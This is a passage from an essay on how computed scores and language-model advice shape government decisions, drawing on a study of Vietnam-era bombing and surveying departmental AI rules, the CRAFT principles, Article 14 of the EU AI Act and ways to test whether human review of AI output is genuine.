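effect of bombing = difference in the later outcome ÷ difference in bombing

Suppose, for example, that the Air Force was 10 percentage points more likely to bomb hamlets just below a threshold than those just above it, and that guerrilla squads were later 3 percentage points more likely to appear in the hamlets just below it. Bombing a hamlet would then raise the chance of a squad appearing there by 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percentage points.

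This works only if the grade affected the hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that the military used the grades of individual hamlets to send ground troops or other resources. The hamlets on either side of the thresholds were similar beforehand. The grades also had no effect during a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated them but planners did not receive them.

The main results compare a hamlet that received no bombing with one that received the average amount:

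| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch was active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
| People had access to a primary school | −16 |
| People took part in non-communist organisations | −13 |

The effects are large, since only 38% of the observations had a guerrilla squad. Near these villages, bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government's control over people, the opposite of what its advocates had expected.

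Bombing reduced security, which lowered the hamlet's score in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. A planner who saw only the new grade would have known that the hamlet was dangerous, but not that earlier bombing had helped make it so.

Dell and Querubin think that civilian deaths drove people to join or help the insurgents. Half the bombs from one commonly used aircraft landed more than 136 metres from the target, and many guerrillas lived among civilians. Interviews with Vietnamese people fit this explanation, but the comparison of hamlets measures the effect of bombing without explaining it. A second comparison is consistent with the first. Hamlets just inside the marines' region suffered fewer attacks than neighbouring hamlets in the army's region, though the two services may have differed in more than their use of firepower.

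These estimates apply to bombing near villages whose scores were close to a threshold. They don't measure the effect of bombing on supply routes or on enemy troops in open battle. They also don't show that bombing always strengthens insurgents, since Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya in which shelled villages produced fewer attacks.

### What the scores hid and who could have objected

The grades may have been fairly accurate. A planner could have learned from a correct E that a hamlet was insecure, but he needed to know whether bombing would make it safer, and the system did not estimate that. VRYAN had the same gap. A rating of 39 would have indicated Soviet weakness, but not whether striking first would leave the Soviet Union better off than waiting. VRYAN also did not choose moves, unlike the language models that played nuclear crises in Payne's simulation.

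In both cases some people knew enough to object, but they had little influence on how others used the score. The KGB officers in London could read British newspapers and see that nobody there was preparing for war, and they complained to a chief who had to satisfy Moscow. Wolf wrote in 1984 that analysts had to judge the "actual situation" as well as the indicators. In Vietnam the district advisers could have explained why a hamlet had a low score, but the planners received only a letter grade. The villagers, who knew best where the bombs had landed, had no say.

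Someone with access to the American computers could have noticed at the time that security tended to fall after bombing. To find out whether the bombing was the cause, they would have needed a fair comparison, which the thresholds provided across thousands of observations. Nobody can check VRYAN this way, because it produced one rating for one country and there is no record of the rating falling below 40.

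Neither case shows how often computed scores mislead governments. Historians are more likely to study a score connected with a war than one that helped a ministry plan its ports, so failures are easier to find than successes.

It's also uncertain what would have happened without the scores. Dell and Querubin measured the effect of bombs, and the Air Force might have dropped just as many if it had chosen its targets from rumours. Showing planners the unrounded scores might not have changed much either, because explanations did little to improve decisions in experiments. A planner who believed that bombing made villages safer would probably have bombed hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 alike.

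## Rules for using the advice in a government office

A minister who sees only that the import contracts scored 68 points knows little more than the planners in Vietnam who saw a letter grade for each hamlet. Her office can tell her more by following a fixed routine, which her private secretary (the official who runs the office) would enforce. Experiments support parts of this routine, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

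### Six steps for a minister's office

The minister records a provisional view before she sees the recommendation. She writes down what she wants to achieve, which option she leans towards, how sure she is and what evidence would change her mind. This guards against automation bias. In experiments, people who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Writing the note takes perhaps half an hour. The bigger drawback is that she may later defend what she wrote, so a stubborn minister should leave out the option she leans towards. The private secretary keeps the note from the people preparing the recommendation, who might tailor it to her, and leaves it out of any question to a language model.

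The office then asks for the reasons and the switching values on the one-page template. These guard against mistaking a fragile lead for a solid one and against accepting reasons made up afterwards. Preparing them takes an analyst a day or two if the ranking comes from a calculation. If it comes from a language model, somebody has to build the calculation first. The page can also make the minister too confident, because explanations barely improved people's decisions in experiments. She should use it to pick one thing to check, such as the notes of the four interviews behind the security score.

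Next, other analysts compare the options by a different method, without knowing the first result. This guards against a recommendation that depends on the method, as when the contracts do better on expected value and the reserve does better on minimax regret. This step takes the most staff time, 20 working days if two analysts work for two weeks, so the office should keep it for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the methods disagree, the minister may simply take the answer she prefers, so the office should decide beforehand how to handle a disagreement. It could look for an option that does well by both methods, such as the contracts combined with standby silos.

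Somebody also has to argue against the recommendation. By the time a paper reaches the minister, several departments may have agreed to it, and nobody wants to reopen the discussion. An opponent might point out, for example, that the scores leave out farm incomes. This takes a capable official about two days and may lose some goodwill. Colleagues may dismiss objections from someone who is only playing a part, so it is better to choose a person who really prefers the second-ranked option, perhaps from the defence ministry. That person needs access to the system to run it with their own assumptions.

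After the decision, the private secretary records what the minister accepted and why. A note might read: "Accepted the cost estimate. Lowered the contracts' security score from 45 to 40 because our ambassador doubts one supplier. The contracts still lead by 2 points." The secretary should also record what any language model contributed. The note takes about 20 minutes to write and helps rebut any later claim that the computer decided. The main drawback is that people who expect publication may be less candid and write something bland.

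Finally, the office sets a date to compare the forecast with the outcome. The forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for instance an 80% probability that suppliers will deliver at least 95% of the grain on time by October 2027. Without a specific forecast, everyone will remember having expected whatever happened. The comparison may take only a day, but a wrong forecast gives the minister's opponents something to quote. The minister may also have left by then, so the office should assign the comparison to a post rather than a person.

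If the cabinet meets tomorrow, the office does not have time for a second analysis. It can still do short versions of the other steps in about two hours, and it should record that it skipped the second analysis.

### What departments allow

Existing rules deal mostly with who writes a document. In 2026 the Irish opposition politician Ged Nash asked ministers how their departments used AI, and The Irish Times collected the answers. The finance department's interim strategy rules out AI-generated speeches, answers to parliament and memos for government, and allows AI only as an aid. The foreign affairs and agriculture departments don't let staff use it to produce policy documents. The enterprise department allows it for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", but holds staff fully responsible for the results. Its minister said in an earlier answer that several officials review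 generated content before publication "where appropriate" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents*, 2025).

A ban on generated text doesn't stop a model from influencing policy. A finance official could ask a chatbot which of three options is best, agree with it and write the memo himself. He would arguably have used AI only as an aid, and the minister might never learn where the idea came from. The Irish defence department's rule addresses this problem more directly, because it prohibits AI tools from replacing human judgement in developing policy. But it's hard to tell from a finished memo whether an official has broken that rule.

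Britain's defence ministry relies more on individuals. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Ministry of Defence* (Pollard, 2026), says that officials may use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation but remain responsible for finalising and approving the results. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Meanwhile, the ministry's leaders asked staff to "be bold" with the tools in a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Healey, Knighton and Pearce).

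The New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2025) has much stricter rules, which it released in November 2025 in reply to an official information request. Staff need a Deputy Secretary's approval before they enter permitted ministry information into a generative AI tool, and again before they use its output in their work. They must also check the output, and they may not open such tools on standard defence devices.

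| Department | What staff may do with AI | Check or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Transport | Draft some official documents, but not replies to parliament or the public | Staff review, edit and approve the final text |
| Ireland, Health | Nothing without an approved business case; never create official documents directly | Risk assessment beforehand |
| Ireland, Children | Use approved tools | Human oversight; staff must disclose generated content |
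| United Kingdom, Defence | Use approved tools to help draft policy and legislation | Individual staff verify; officials approve |
| New Zealand, Defence | Use permitted information and checked output | A Deputy Secretary approves both |

Individual checking takes little time or money, but the person who wrote a text with a model is often also the one who checks it. British guidance on model assurance requires a different person to do the checking. Without a central record, the ministry also can't find the affected papers if a model turns out to be faulty. New Zealand's approval process involves a second person and probably leaves a record. But a Deputy Secretary who receives 30 requests a day may approve them without reading them, and staff who find the wait too long may use a chatbot at home.

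A central record would also help to settle public disputes. According to AiF's *Telegraph*, a Russian news item about the British newspaper's investigation, journalists ran 260 recent government publications through a program that detects machine-written text. The program classed 7% of them as wholly or partly written by AI, and attributed 85% of the text in one defence ministry report to AI. This is a second-hand account, and such detectors make mistakes. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, two or three of the roughly 18 flagged documents would be false alarms. The program also can't show whether anyone checked the facts in a document, which matters more than whether a person or AI wrote it.

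The public learns even less from ministers' answers about their own use of chatbots. Tech.eu reports that neither Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both use AI privately. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. In reply to a similar request, the Scottish Government said it held no transcripts because its ministers don't use language models for government business.

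These answers may all be true, but a minister who reads a chatbot's account of grain markets at home will still remember it at work. Advice from a model can also reach her through her staff. In November 2026 a photographer caught one of the British prime minister's speechwriters asking ChatGPT for feedback on a draft, as described in LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI*. The prime minister's office said that the speech already existed, and the suggestions reportedly weren't used. For policy advice, asking "Did a model suggest any option, figure or argument in this paper?" would be more useful than asking "Do you use chatbots?"

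The Irish limits may change. A paper for a cabinet committee, reported in The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), described AI use across the public service as uneven and mostly limited to drafting, summarising and processing documents. It proposed a co-ordinated national approach so that departments could reuse what works.

### The CRAFT principles

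Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, published *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* in July 2026. It offers rules for the whole of policymaking. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that policymakers decide whether to use a model, for which tasks, with what information and on whose computers. They should make these choices deliberately and not accept a supplier's defaults. They should also stay able to do the work without the model, because analysts who stop reading and drafting may lose the skill. The grain ministry could have its staff summarise one batch of documents by hand every month. This takes time, but it gives the ministry summaries to compare with the model's.

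Rigour means treating everything a model produces as unverified until somebody has checked it against the original sources and, where necessary, specialists have judged it. Fourie and colleagues don't say how much checking is enough when a model has processed 4,000 documents, so the ministry would have to set its own sample size.

Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to. Fourie and colleagues add that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place, a condition departments could easily overlook. An official who had ten minutes to approve a model's summary and no access to the source documents can be blamed for an error but had no real chance to prevent it.

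Fairness concerns people and ideas that are missing from a model's training data. At each stage, officials should ask whom the model has probably left out or misrepresented, and look for other sources. If few small farmers write online in English, for example, a model may describe the country's farming from the point of view of large exporters. The ministry would then need to interview small farmers, because asking the same model for a more balanced answer wouldn't supply the missing facts.

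Transparency means stating where and how officials used a model, with more detail if it contributed to the substance of the advice and not just the wording. One line might be enough if the model only corrected grammar. If it suggested a policy option, such as standby silos, the policy paper should say so. Fourie and colleagues argue that officials should disclose their use of a model because people need to know how a policy came about to accept it as legitimate. They don't consider undisclosed use plagiarism, because a model is not an author whose work somebody could steal.

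Their disclosure shows how hard this is to do well. They used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise parts of the text, to draft the summary table and to edit the final version. They say they verified all facts and sources and that the argument is theirs. That is more than most policy papers disclose, but a reader still can't tell which sources the model found, or whether it missed any that contradict the argument.

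The principles seem sensible, but the paper includes no test of whether offices that adopt them make fewer mistakes. They fit the six steps fairly well. Their main addition is the concern about the loss of skills, which happens over years and would not show up in a check of any single recommendation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system.

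Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. This requirement applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for people's decisions, as decision-support systems do.

Being aware of automation bias does little to help an official who has no time to check a system's advice. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, which doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Even if a supplier can show that its screen displays a warning, it is hard to show what an official was thinking when she clicked "accept". The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable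 training and authority.

Advice on national policy mostly seems to fall outside these duties. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds law enforcement and border control. The annex also covers the courts, elections and the safety of critical infrastructure, but has no entry for advising a minister on a choice between policies. A system that ranks a grain reserve against import contracts is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that decides which households qualify for food aid probably is. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a model that advised solely on a military crisis.

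This distinction follows from the law's focus on harm to identifiable people. The result is odd, because a wrong answer about the national food supply could hurt far more people than a wrong answer about one household. But extending the annex to all policy advice would be impractical, since it might cover every economist's spreadsheet that contains a learned model. A ministry can get much of the benefit by writing Article 14's requirements into its contract with a supplier.

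Even systems on the list have more time than the original law gave them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, and some systems already on the market get a further grace period. The amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

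### Measuring whether review is real

Departmental rules, CRAFT and Article 14 all depend on a person to review a system's output. Critics object that under time pressure this review becomes a formality. A minister with 40 papers to approve in three hours has four and a half minutes for each, and her signature looks the same whether she read a paper or not. More signatures may not help. Two officials who each miss 30% of faults will both miss the same fault only 9% of the time if they check independently, but 30% of the time if the second signs because the first did.

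The AI Act makes this distinction in one case. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, and that a countersignature isn't enough. A minister's office could copy this for its most important papers by having two officials write down their objections before seeing each other's.

The objection describes a real danger, but an office can measure how far it applies. The simplest measure is how often review changes the advice. Suppose an independent check of old papers shows that 10% contained a fault that should have changed the recommendation. Reviewers who noticed every such fault would change about six papers out of 60, and the chance that they would change one or none is about 1%. So few changes would therefore suggest that the reviewers were missing faults. Without the independent check, a low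 rate of changes could mean either careless reviewers or excellent advice.

The office should count only changes to an option, a figure or a condition, because staff who have to meet a target can always make trivial edits. It can also use the minister's provisional views to check for selective adherence, which is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's own view. If she asks for further checks on 2 of 30 papers that agree with her provisional view and on 15 of 30 that don't, she is examining unwelcome advice much more strictly.

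Planting errors measures reviewers' attention more directly. One trusted official adds a known error to a paper, records it, and removes it before anyone acts on the paper. Airports test their security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors in quiet weeks and 6 of 20 in busy ones, time pressure is very probably weakening the review, but with samples this small, the true catch rate in busy weeks could be from about 12% to 54%.

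Planting errors may make staff feel that their superiors are trying to catch them out, so staff should know in advance that it will happen and that the results concern the procedure rather than individuals. There is also a small risk that a planted error survives into a real decision. As in model checks, the errors should include more than wrong totals. For example, some could be missing options or reasons that don't match the calculation.

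The Irish and British ministers who answered questions about AI explained who approves a document, but gave no figures on how often approval led to changes. When asked whether his department used AI to answer parliamentary questions, Pollard (2025) replied in *Ministry of Defence* that ministers sign off every answer. A member of parliament could then ask how many drafts the ministers had sent back.

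If the figures are poor, telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help when they have four minutes per paper. The office could send the minister 10 papers instead of 40 and let officials decide the rest under their own names, which would give her 18 minutes for each.
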